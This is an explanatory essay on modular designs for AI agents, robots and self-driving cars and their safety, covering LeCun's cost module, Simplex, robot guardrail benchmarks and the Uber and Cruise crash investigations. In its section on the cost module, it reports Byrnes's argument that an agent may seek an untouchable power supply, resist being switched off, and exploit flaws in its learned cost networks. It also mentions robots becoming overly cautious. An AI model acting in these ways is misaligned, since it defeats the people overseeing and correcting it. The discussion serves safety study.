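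### Why Soar did not lead to general AI

Laird rated Soar on 15 capabilities that a general intelligence should have, and gave eight a "yes", five a "partial" and two a "no". The two rated "no" were a sense of self and a large body of commonsense knowledge. He conceded that a harsher judge would lower many of the others to "partial", since a few successful demonstrations do not prove that a capability works for every task.

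The biggest gap he sees is the lack of an agent that can build itself up from basic knowledge. Rosie, a Soar agent that people teach in English, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including Sudoku. But it understands only restricted language and gets very little further without close human guidance. Soar's memories have held tens of millions of items without becoming too slow for real-time use, so the difficulty was filling them, and here neural networks had the advantage that Sutton described.

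Supporters reply that the basic plan is sound even if its contents are thin. In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model" of the mind, now called the Common Model of Cognition. It has five components: perception, working memory, a memory for facts, a memory for skills, and motor control. Learning changes what the memories contain but never how the components connect. Planning and language have no modules of their own, so they must arise from repeated cycles of processing. Laird finds it striking how similarly Soar and ACT-R handle information. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the two designs were independent, but Soar took its method of ranking memories from ACT-R. The two architectures could share a mistake, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

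Language models offer a way to fill the memories. Soar's publications include a 2022 paper by Kirk, Wray, Lindes and Laird on prompting language models to help an agent learn tasks. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), language models write Soar rules from plain-language descriptions, and *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) covers both architectures. This arrangement is attractive for safety because people can read each rule before it runs and a fixed procedure still governs its use. But language models can write rules much faster than people can check them, and a generated rule may lack a recorded reason, as MYCIN's rule about tetracycline did.

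### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning, proposed a different combination in a 2022 position paper, while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He kept the fixed arrangement of modules but wanted trained neural networks inside most of them. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* presents six:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
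- The world model predicts how that state would change, including in response to the agent's actions.
- The cost module reduces a state to one number, the agent's "discomfort". Engineers hard-wire one part of it, the intrinsic cost. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.
- The actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- Short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs.
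- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. In an example from VentureBeat, an agent needs something to drive in a nail, so the configurator sets perception to look for heavy, solid objects.

The agent has a fast mode and a slow one. In the fast mode, as LeCun (2022) sets it out in a slide presentation, perception encodes the sensor data x as a state, s[0] = Enc(x), and the actor responds directly with an action A(s[0]). In the slow mode the agent plans. It uses the world model to predict the result of each possible action a,

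s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]),

and looks for the sequence of actions that minimises the total cost over T steps,

C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).

Suppose a robot can carry hot soup to a table by two routes. Each step has a cost of 1, and the engineers have set a cost of 50 for bringing anything hot near a child. The direct route takes four steps but passes a toddler, so its total cost is 54. The detour takes seven steps, for a total cost of 7, so the robot takes the detour.

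LeCun's claim of safety by design rests on this calculation. LeCun (2023) calls the approach "objective-driven AI" and argues that it leads to machines people can control and steer. Engineers would write guardrails into the intrinsic cost, and the agent would have to take them into account in every plan. Training could not change the guardrails, because LeCun (2022) requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable.

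The guardrails are weaker than they sound. Soar's rejection of an operator is final, but in LeCun's design other costs can outweigh a cost of 50. If the detour were 60 steps long, the robot would walk past the toddler. The calculation also depends on two trained networks. If the world model fails to predict where the toddler will be, the direct route has a total cost of 4. The configurator can also modulate the intrinsic cost to suit the task, which is hard to reconcile with making that cost immutable.

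### What belongs in the cost module

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote the best-known critique of the design. He accepts that it might lead to controllable AI, but only after somebody works out exactly what to put in the intrinsic cost, a hard problem that LeCun's paper covers in a few sentences.

The paper suggests drives including hunger, pain and curiosity, which Byrnes points out make an agent harder to control. If an agent is driven to keep its battery charged and predicts that people might not recharge it, its best plan may be to secure a power supply that nobody can take away. Byrnes thinks leaving out these three drives would not be enough, because almost any goal gives an agent similar reasons to stay switched on and gain resources.

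The paper also suggests drives towards kindness, such as a lower cost when people nearby are happy. Unlike a battery's charge, happiness can't be measured with a gauge. Byrnes guesses that engineers would ask people to label videos, train a network to predict the labels, and then freeze the network inside the cost module. The hard-wired part would then contain a learned network, whose scores could be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. The critic could be wrong in the same way about a plan unlike any the agent has tried. The search makes both problems worse, because an actor looking for the lowest cost will tend to find cases where the networks wrongly predict a low one. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent edits films of happy people until some odd texture produces an extremely good score, and then has a reason to stop anyone from turning the film off.

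Byrnes had to guess how the module would work, so his examples do not prove that every version would fail. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds to him by proposing changes to the architecture. But he is right that a guardrail offers no safety until somebody can specify it, and nobody has yet specified one for kindness.

Byrnes does see some value in the separate modules. Even if the world model and the critic both consist of unreadable numbers, researchers know where each is stored, what job it does and how training changes it. This gives them places to intervene, though it helps much less than the readable facts in Soar's working memory do. It is uncertain how separate the modules would stay. Meta AI's description assumes that all six are differentiable, so a training signal can pass backwards from one module into those that feed it. If engineers train them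 together, replacing one may disrupt the others, as Sculley and colleagues warned. Ivan Vendrov's *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* compares the likely safety work to that on self-driving cars, where engineers can debug individual components but need constant testing to catch interactions between them.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is pursuing the idea at his company AMI Labs, a $1.03 billion bet according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He considers large language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), a report from a conference that July. The research centres on JEPA, which trains a world model to predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 gave a mathematical proof in support of JEPA's training target but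 showed that current models are brittle. Better predictions would help a robot foresee where the toddler will be, but they would not determine what the cost module should contain.

In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice president of world models, said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that AMI had explored uses with partners in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

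## Robots: from layered behaviours to vision-language-action models

LeCun's agent would perceive its surroundings, predict the results of its actions and then carry out the best plan. Shakey, a wheeled robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972, worked in roughly this order. It used a camera to find walls and large blocks in a few specially prepared rooms, and stored what it found as logical statements in a world model. A planner then searched for a series of actions to reach a goal, such as pushing a block into the next room, and another program carried them out.

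Roboticists call this design sense-plan-act, and it dominated the field until the mid-1980s. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* describes how information flowed one way, from sensors to world model to plan to motors, and the robot ran a finished plan much as a computer runs a program. This was good for inspection, because an engineer could read both the world model and the plan before the robot moved.

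It was also slow. If ten actions are possible at each step, a six-step plan has a million candidates, and somebody may move the block while the planner is still searching. The plan can also fail partway through: if the wheels slip and the robot stops short of a doorway, its next turn may send it into the wall. Gat calls one result "running researcher syndrome", because somebody has to chase the robot and press the emergency stop. Most of these robots had some internal feedback and could correct some errors themselves, but the researcher was often the only independent backup.

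### Dividing a robot by activity

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the builders of these robots had divided them in the wrong place. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985), he points out that a pipeline does nothing until every piece exists. Anyone who later changes one piece must preserve its interfaces or change the neighbouring pieces too.

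Brooks proposed dividing the robot by activity instead. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders about, level 2 heads for distant places that look reachable, and level 3 builds a map and plans routes. The levels continue up to level 7, which reasons about how objects behave. Engineers build level 0 as a complete control system, debug it thoroughly and never alter it. They then add level 1 on top, and so on. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture.

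Brooks's subsumption architecture replaced one kind of module with another, though it is often remembered as a revolt against modules. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) contrasts modules that process information with modules that generate behaviour. A perception module produces a list of objects, which is useless until other modules act on it, whereas a collision-avoidance layer can keep a robot out of people's way on its own. This made part-by-part testing more realistic, since engineers could test each new layer in a real corridor.

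Each layer is a network of finite state machines, tiny programs that are always in one of a fixed set of states and change state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The machines share no memory and communicate only over wires. A higher layer takes control by tapping into a lower layer's wire. In inhibition, a message on the tap briefly blocks the wire. Suppression also sends the tap's message down the wire, and the receiving machine handles it as if it had come from the original sender.

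In most of Brooks's robots the clock ticked every 0.04 seconds, and a message from a higher layer took over a lower layer's wire for two ticks. The higher layer therefore had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it crashed, the lower layer regained the wire within 0.08 seconds, and no part had to detect the crash. This contains the failure elegantly, but only if the broken layer stops sending messages, because a layer that keeps sending bad commands stays in control.

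Brooks's first robot, Allen, had three such layers. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, added up the pushes and moved the robot in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stopped Allen if something was directly ahead. The second layer chose a random heading every ten seconds, and the third steered towards distant places, while the stopping reflex kept working unchanged. Tom and Jerry, a pair of toy cars, had three layers on a single chip with 256 logic gates. They chased moving objects, and their lowest layer stopped them from hitting what they chased.

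### Where the layers got tangled

Herbert was a more ambitious robot, with 24 small processors and 30 infrared sensors, built to find soda cans in an office and bring them back. Gat wrote that its abilities were impressive and that no later subsumption robot had yet matched it, but that there was no record of it ever completing a retrieval flawlessly.

Gat designed a rival architecture, so he is not a neutral judge, but he quotes Hartley and Pipitone, who had tried subsumption themselves and found it "not sufficiently modular". Higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers could not design them independently. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, could mean redesigning the whole controller. In Parnas's terms, the lower layers hid none of their internal workings from the higher ones. Altering level 0 was dangerous because the layers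 above depended on its internal wiring, so Brooks's rule of never altering it was more than a convenience. Brooks's later programming language dealt with part of this problem by grouping the machines into behaviours that could not access one another's internals.

Hartley and Pipitone also found that a low layer should sometimes override a high one. This matters for safety because a collision reflex is a poor backup if the route planner can suppress it. Allen's reflex kept working because Brooks wired the robot that way, but another designer could have wired the same architecture differently.

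Keeping almost no memory also caused trouble. Brooks argued that a robot should sense the world instead of storing a description of it, because the world is its own best model and is always up to date. But a sonar pulse that hits a smooth wall at an angle can bounce away and never return. The robot then fails to detect the wall and, with no memory of it, may drive into it.

### Controllers that report their own failures

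Tooth, a small robot from 1989 that collected foam cups, kept the layers, but its higher layers gave input or advice to the lower ones instead of overwriting their results. Tooth and its outdoor successor ran dozens of trials without failing, though their task was easier than Herbert's. However, giving Tooth a new task required rewriting its program.

At about the same time, at least three groups, including Gat's, arrived more or less independently at a design with three layers:

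- The controller runs fast feedback loops, such as following a wall, and remembers as little as possible.
- The sequencer chooses which loop to run next and keeps track of what has happened so far.
- The deliberator does the slow work, mainly planning, and makes predictions about the future.

The layers run as separate processes, so the robot can keep avoiding obstacles while the deliberator searches for a plan.

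Gat adds a rule that controllers should "fail cognizantly". He thinks it is impossible to write routines that never fail on a real robot, so programmers should aim for routines that always detect their failures. A routine for grasping a can might check whether the fingers have closed completely, which would mean that the can is not between them. The sequencer can then try again or request a new plan. Faults are also easier to trace because they are reported where they occur. To limit the damage from false information, Gat also requires most of what the controller stores to expire after a fixed time.

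However, a routine that checks itself relies on its own sensors. If the sonar misses a wall, the wall-following routine may report that it is working correctly.

### A simple controller that can take over

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described Simplex, a design in which a separate component does the checking. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's, shows the three components: a complex subsystem that performs well, a simple and highly reliable fallback, and logic that checks for danger and switches between the first two. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) explains that the switch gives control to the verified fallback whenever the system approaches the boundary of its safe range. Engineers have since applied the idea to aircraft and spacecraft, and it resembles the independent checkers in some self-driving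 cars.

Consider a delivery robot that moves at speed v, brakes at a rate a, and needs a time t to react. It needs a stopping distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 2 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the stopping distance is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 metres. The switch must therefore give control to the brakes when an obstacle is 1.2 metres away, regardless of the main planner's output. The engineers have to verify the brakes, the switch and the sensors that feed them, but not the planner. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the pattern as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of the other.

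Simplex reverses the order of authority in subsumption by letting the simple part overrule the complex one. It comes closest of these robot designs to independent backup, but if the planner and the switch share a sensor, both can miss the same glass door, as Soar's rules could. Simplex also requires someone to specify where the safe range ends, which is easy for braking distance but much harder for most of what a household robot might do wrong.

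### One network from camera to motor

The main controller of a recent robot is often a part that nobody can verify. A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one early example, RT-2, represents movements as tokens, the units in which language models read and write text. The network predicts the next piece of a movement much as it would predict the next word. It does the work of Shakey's whole chain, but produces no object list or written plan that an engineer could read along the way.

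In exchange, the robot can follow instructions that nobody programmed. Google DeepMind released its Gemini Robotics 2 models on July 30, 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, gives the example of telling a humanoid to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin. Performance is still uneven: the release figures collected by Utomo (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2* include success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb and 36% for screwing one in.

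Google DeepMind pairs the action model with a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which talks to people, plans the steps and tracks progress. It hands the movements over to whichever action model the developer has connected (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). This is close to the three-layer design, with the reasoning model as both deliberator and sequencer.

The split makes some part-by-part testing possible again, because researchers can keep the reasoning model and replace whatever carries out its instructions. In Google DeepMind's tests, ER 2 scored 74.0% when it directed a person operating the robot by remote control, 60.0% with an action model on a real robot, and 42.9% with one in simulation. The gap between the first two scores suggests that many of the failures come from the action model or from communication with it. A human operator can also make sense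 of a vague instruction, so the 74% probably overstates the reasoning model's ability.

The system is weaker by Gat's rule about detecting failures. In 82.4% of video tests, ER 2 correctly identified whether a task had succeeded. It placed video frames in the correct one of five stages of progress 57.4% of the time. A sequencer that misjudges success in more than one in six tests will sometimes continue with a plan that has already failed.

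Its results on two safety tests improved sharply over the previous version, ER 1.6. Utomo gives these scores from the release charts, along with those of two general-purpose models:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

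These are large gains for a few months of work, but 93% is low for a safety device. If the rate carried over to a workshop where people came within a metre of the robot fifty times a day, ER 2 would get three or four of those encounters wrong.

Google DeepMind forbids users to rely on the models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport (*Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). The earlier version 1.5 had a feature that stopped the robot when people came near, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

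Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends three further layers for the version that runs on the robot itself. A reasoning model should judge whether an action makes sense, low-level controllers should handle collision-free motion, balance and force, and the hardware should have built-in safety functions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* gave much the same advice for the first version in 2025. The action model has improved a good deal since then, but Google DeepMind still recommends separate controllers.

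### Handing over a knife

Kim and colleagues generalise this kind of advice, arguing that robots built on foundation models need modular guardrails. Their design has two gates that no command can bypass. A decision gate screens each plan for actions that make no sense or would endanger somebody, and an action gate limits the robot's movements. The guardrails should not share parameters or training objectives with the model they guard.

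Kim and colleagues contrast this with the view that safety belongs inside the model, and that developers should train it well enough that it does not propose dangerous actions. The increase in following safety instructions from 47.2% to 97.9% gives this view some support. They reply that even a well-trained model can fail in an unfamiliar situation, and then nothing stops the motors from carrying out its mistake.

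Handing over a knife has been cited as a case that no single mechanism can handle. Suppose a robot holds a knife by the handle and offers it blade first. A collision filter checks distances, speeds and joint limits. It has to let the gripper approach the person's hand for any handover to happen, and a slow, smooth approach with the blade in front can satisfy every limit. An engineer could add a rule about knives, but scissors, broken glass and hot soldering irons would need rules too, and the list of rules would keep growing, as it did for the expert system XCON.

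A reasoning model can recognise that the blade is pointing the wrong way, but it may be too slow if the person reaches out early or stumbles. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, took about 20 seconds for each safety check, and that one task needed ten or more checks. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct humanoids, allows a cloud model half a second to stop the robot after its camera disconnects, whereas a fixed monitor would stop it at once. In half a second, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres, which is enough to reach somebody's hand.

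Handling the knife therefore requires both mechanisms, one to choose the grip before the arm moves and one to limit speed and force while it moves. The two mechanisms also need to share information. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks in. If the decision gate can only reject the plan, the robot freezes with the pan in its hand. Kim and colleagues propose that the monitoring layer convert the danger into a minimum distance from the child, perhaps 1 metre instead of the usual 0.3. The action gate can enforce that distance while the robot takes the pan somewhere else.

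Their position paper argues from cases, but Zhu and colleagues tested a similar arrangement. They gave six leading models control of a robot arm for 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones, and counted dangerous near misses as harm. Harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip, both of which can happen even when the arm's path is free of collisions.

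Zhu and colleagues then added gates that review the task, each action, and each operation that the robot cannot undo, such as opening the gripper. To avoid the 20-second wait, they used fast models that return only a score or a choice. Harm fell for all six models, and four caused none on the physical robot. With only thirteen tasks, though, a robot that caused harm in one task out of five would still complete all thirteen without causing harm about once in eighteen attempts.

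These results support adding guardrails to current models, but they do not establish that guardrails will always be necessary. The wide range of harm rates also shows that the choice of model matters a great deal. A robot can also avoid harm by doing too little, for example by refusing to hand anyone a knife. Zhu and colleagues found that some models became overly cautious when people were near the physical robot.

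*Tripwire* (2026) combines slow reasoning with fast reactions by having an AI agent write its own interrupts in advance, so that a small program can react without waiting for the agent to think. Across 168 scenes, one robot control policy touched a person in 86 when it ran alone and in 32 with the interrupts. But 42% of the runs with interrupts ended with neither contact nor a finished task. The result also depended on which model wrote the interrupts. In a set of 40 scenes, the robot touched the person in 9 with GPT-6.1 Sol and in 17 with Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote about half as many interrupts per run.

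Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Kim and colleagues admit that a guardrail built from a foundation model may share training data with the model it guards, and therefore make some of the same mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' design, the planner and all three gates use the same written safety policy and the same cameras. A hazard that the policy omits or the cameras do not capture could get past all of them.

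A guardrail also cannot check what its interface leaves out. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes agents that revise their own working instructions, with a gate that accepts a new fact only if it cites a tool's output. The gate kept guesses out, but the tools reported only the position of the gripper's tip, and the back of the right finger sits 12 millimetres lower. In all seven unsafe test runs, the back of that finger made contact first. In six of them, the agent had moved the tip to 12 millimetres above the table, which left the finger almost no clearance. The gate could not have accepted a warning about the finger, because no tool reported its position.

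## Modular self-driving cars and what crash investigators could trace

Self-driving cars depend on their interfaces as much as robot arms do, but they move faster and operate among people who never agreed to take part. For years, engineers built their software as a chain of modules. Two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2023, are documented well enough to trace faults along such a chain at intervals of roughly a tenth of a second.

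The classic chain has five stages:

- Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position and a label such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian".
- Tracking links each object to its earlier positions, which gives its speed and direction.
- Prediction proposes paths that each object might take over the next few seconds.
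- Planning chooses a path and speed for the car that keep clear of those objects.
- Control turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

Some of these stages may contain trained networks, but the chain is still modular because engineers decide what each stage passes to the next. For example, the planner receives only a list of objects and their predicted paths, not the camera image, so it cannot avoid a person whom the perception stage left off that list. In *HySAFE-AI*, Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025) say this design is easier to interpret than an end-to-end network, but they name cascading errors between modules as one of its main weaknesses.

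### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for faults in electronics and software, suits a modular design because it passes safety requirements down to individual components. Engineers start with a hazard to the whole vehicle, such as brakes that fail to respond. They rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily a driver could prevent it. These ratings determine the hazard's level, from A to D, with D the most demanding. The engineers then set a safety goal, derive requirements from it, and assign each requirement to a component, which inherits the hazard's level.

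Engineers may also split a level D requirement between two components that each meet level B, if they can show that the two are sufficiently independent. Both this rule and the backup calculation for two control channels depend on the assumption that few failures have a shared cause.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a car can also hit somebody when every sensor works and the software does what its designers specified. The designers may have left out a situation, or the sensors may be unable to handle it. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers these functional insufficiencies. Developers who follow it look for conditions that trigger them, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, and search for dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. This is harder to turn into requirements for a component. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*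 (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), a report on a seminar of safety experts, calls the standard "notoriously ambiguous" about how to assess machine learning.

Investigators found no broken sensor or failed component behind either of the two crashes.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's records from Uber. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the system labelled the woman and where it expected her to go:

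| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
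| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system tracked her until the crash, but the prediction module could not use most of the recorded data. Whenever her label changed, the module ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the module treated her as stationary even though she was walking towards the car's lane. When a label lasted a little longer, the module relied heavily on how things with that label usually behave. Vehicles and bicycles usually travel along their lane, so it predicted that she would too.

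Consistently labelling her as a pedestrian might have saved her, because the module could then have used her movement to predict that she would cross. But it did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for anyone away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people jaywalked. It trained its operators for jaywalkers, partly with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

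The planner's output was reasonable given its input. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned a path to the right of what appeared to be a stationary object. Three-tenths of a second later, that path was no longer possible and the system detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second in an emergency, to prevent violent braking at false alarms and give the operator time to take over. No alarm sounded during that second. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits, and Uber had ruled out maximum braking just to soften a collision. The system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit her at 39 mph.

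The one-second delay is the best-known fault in the case, but removing it would have made little difference on its own. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second that passed. If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds, it would have lost about

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second,

or 8 mph, before reaching her. It was travelling at 43 mph at that point, so it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, and the system's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, it would have slowed to about 27 mph in those 1.2 seconds. Only an earlier prediction would have given the car room to stop.

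### Missing backups and later repairs

The Volvo had a factory-installed emergency braking system that could have served as an independent checker, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was in control. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but when a British laboratory staged the crash on a closed course, the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

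That left the operator as the only backup. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer.

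Uber had made this job harder. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It rarely reviewed the video from the cameras that faced its operators, and it had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed these weaknesses as contributing factors, along with the woman's decision to cross there, possibly because of drug use, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, for inviting developers to submit safety reports without requiring or evaluating them. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

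NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement, describes the changes that Uber made before it resumed testing that December. Each one corresponds to a particular module or interface:

| Location | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Between tracking and prediction | A new label erased earlier positions | Prediction uses all earlier positions |
| Prediction | Crossing away from a crosswalk was not a likely goal | Crossing anywhere is a possible goal |
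| Planning | One-second delay, and no hard braking to soften a crash | No delay, and hard braking allowed |
| Between Uber's system and the Volvo's | Volvo's emergency braking switched off | New radar frequency and rules for priority, so both can run |

Perception had improved as well. Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its new software, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted her path correctly and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed these specific faults, though it ran the test itself, on a case its engineers had already studied. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, whereas the delay had been meant to prevent false alarms at up to 45 mph.

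### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran taxis in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On October 2, 2023, one of them hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. Times are relative to the taxi's first contact with the woman:

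- −7.9 seconds: She enters a crosswalk against the signal. The taxi predicts that she will be out of its lane in time, and keeps accelerating towards the crosswalk.
- −4.8 seconds: The predicted paths of the woman and a human-driven Nissan in the next lane are consistent with a collision. The taxi's software does not consider that possibility.
- −2.9 seconds: The Nissan hits her.
- −2.0 seconds: The taxi loses track of her, and from then on detects her only intermittently.
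- −0.78 seconds: She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it.
- −0.25 seconds: The taxi issues commands to brake and steer.
- 0 seconds: It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel then runs over her.
- +1.78 seconds: It comes to a stop.
- +1.83 seconds: It starts to move again, and drags her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise wrote in a blog post that its taxi "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. According to Koopman's account of Exponent's analysis, the taxi would have avoided her completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane. A human driver could hardly have reacted that fast, but fast reactions are one of the main reasons to expect automated cars to be safer.

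One module's decision caused the second movement. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the Collision Detection Subsystem both detected collisions and chose the car's response. The car would either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic, depending on what it had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case the module recorded a side impact and commanded the taxi to pull over.

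The mistake began earlier in the software pipeline. The module located the impact using tracking data from just before it, when the woman was so close that the taxi's own body partly hid her from the lidar, and the tracker had her position wrong. The map contributed too, because it did not show that the taxi was already in the outermost lane and did not need to pull over. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly after the collision but did not classify or track them. The taxi stopped only because her body made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

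Cruise had assumed that a car is usually safer at the side of the road than in a traffic lane. Engineers call such a stopping place a "minimal risk condition", although Koopman points out that the definition does not require the risk to be minimal. He suggests that criticism of Cruise taxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make them move out of the way quickly. Remote assistants connected to the taxi within five seconds, but it was already pulling over.

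### One module recalled

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 copies of its driving software. It identified the Collision Detection Subsystem as the defective equipment and updated only that module. Cruise reported that with the update, the taxi would have stayed where it was.

This repair was precise but narrow. Updating the collision-response module would not make the taxi brake earlier, keep track of a person whom another car had just hit, or slow down for someone in a crosswalk. NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency closed it in January 2025, partly because of the recall and partly because Cruise had ceased operations and none of its software was still driving on public roads.

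Cruise's handling of the aftermath did as much as the crash to end its driverless service in California. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3, according to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. Staff played or tried to play the full video in three meetings, but poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left it out. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and did not interview the regulators.

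Fault tracing therefore requires readable interfaces, but someone also has to hand over the records, and outsiders have to be able to check them. Uber gave the NTSB a comprehensive set of data, but Cruise chose and paid its own investigators and published Exponent's analysis with parts blacked out.

### Why the modules did not prevent the crashes

Investigators could use the records to identify which label, prediction or decision had gone wrong, and engineers could change the module or interface responsible. Being able to trace and fix faults did not protect the two women, because the worst faults lay in what one module passed to another and in the designers' built-in assumptions. The crashes fit Leveson's view that safety is a property of the whole system.

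Testing each module separately could easily have missed the fault in Tempe. Suppose two perception modules each label a pedestrian correctly in 90 out of 100 frames, at ten frames a second. One makes all ten of its mistakes in the first second, while the other makes one mistake every second. Under Uber's original rule, the second module's mistakes would erase the pedestrian's history every second, so the prediction module would never have more than nine-tenths of a second of her movement to work with. Someone testing perception would have to know about this rule in another module to see that the second perception module is far more dangerous.

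Troubitsyna and colleagues report that seminar participants agreed that engineers can measure a trained component's performance but not its safety, and that nobody yet has a systematic way to derive the performance each component needs from the safety of the whole vehicle. Under ISO 26262, engineers derive component requirements in this way for malfunctions, but the method works best when they can state what a component should do.

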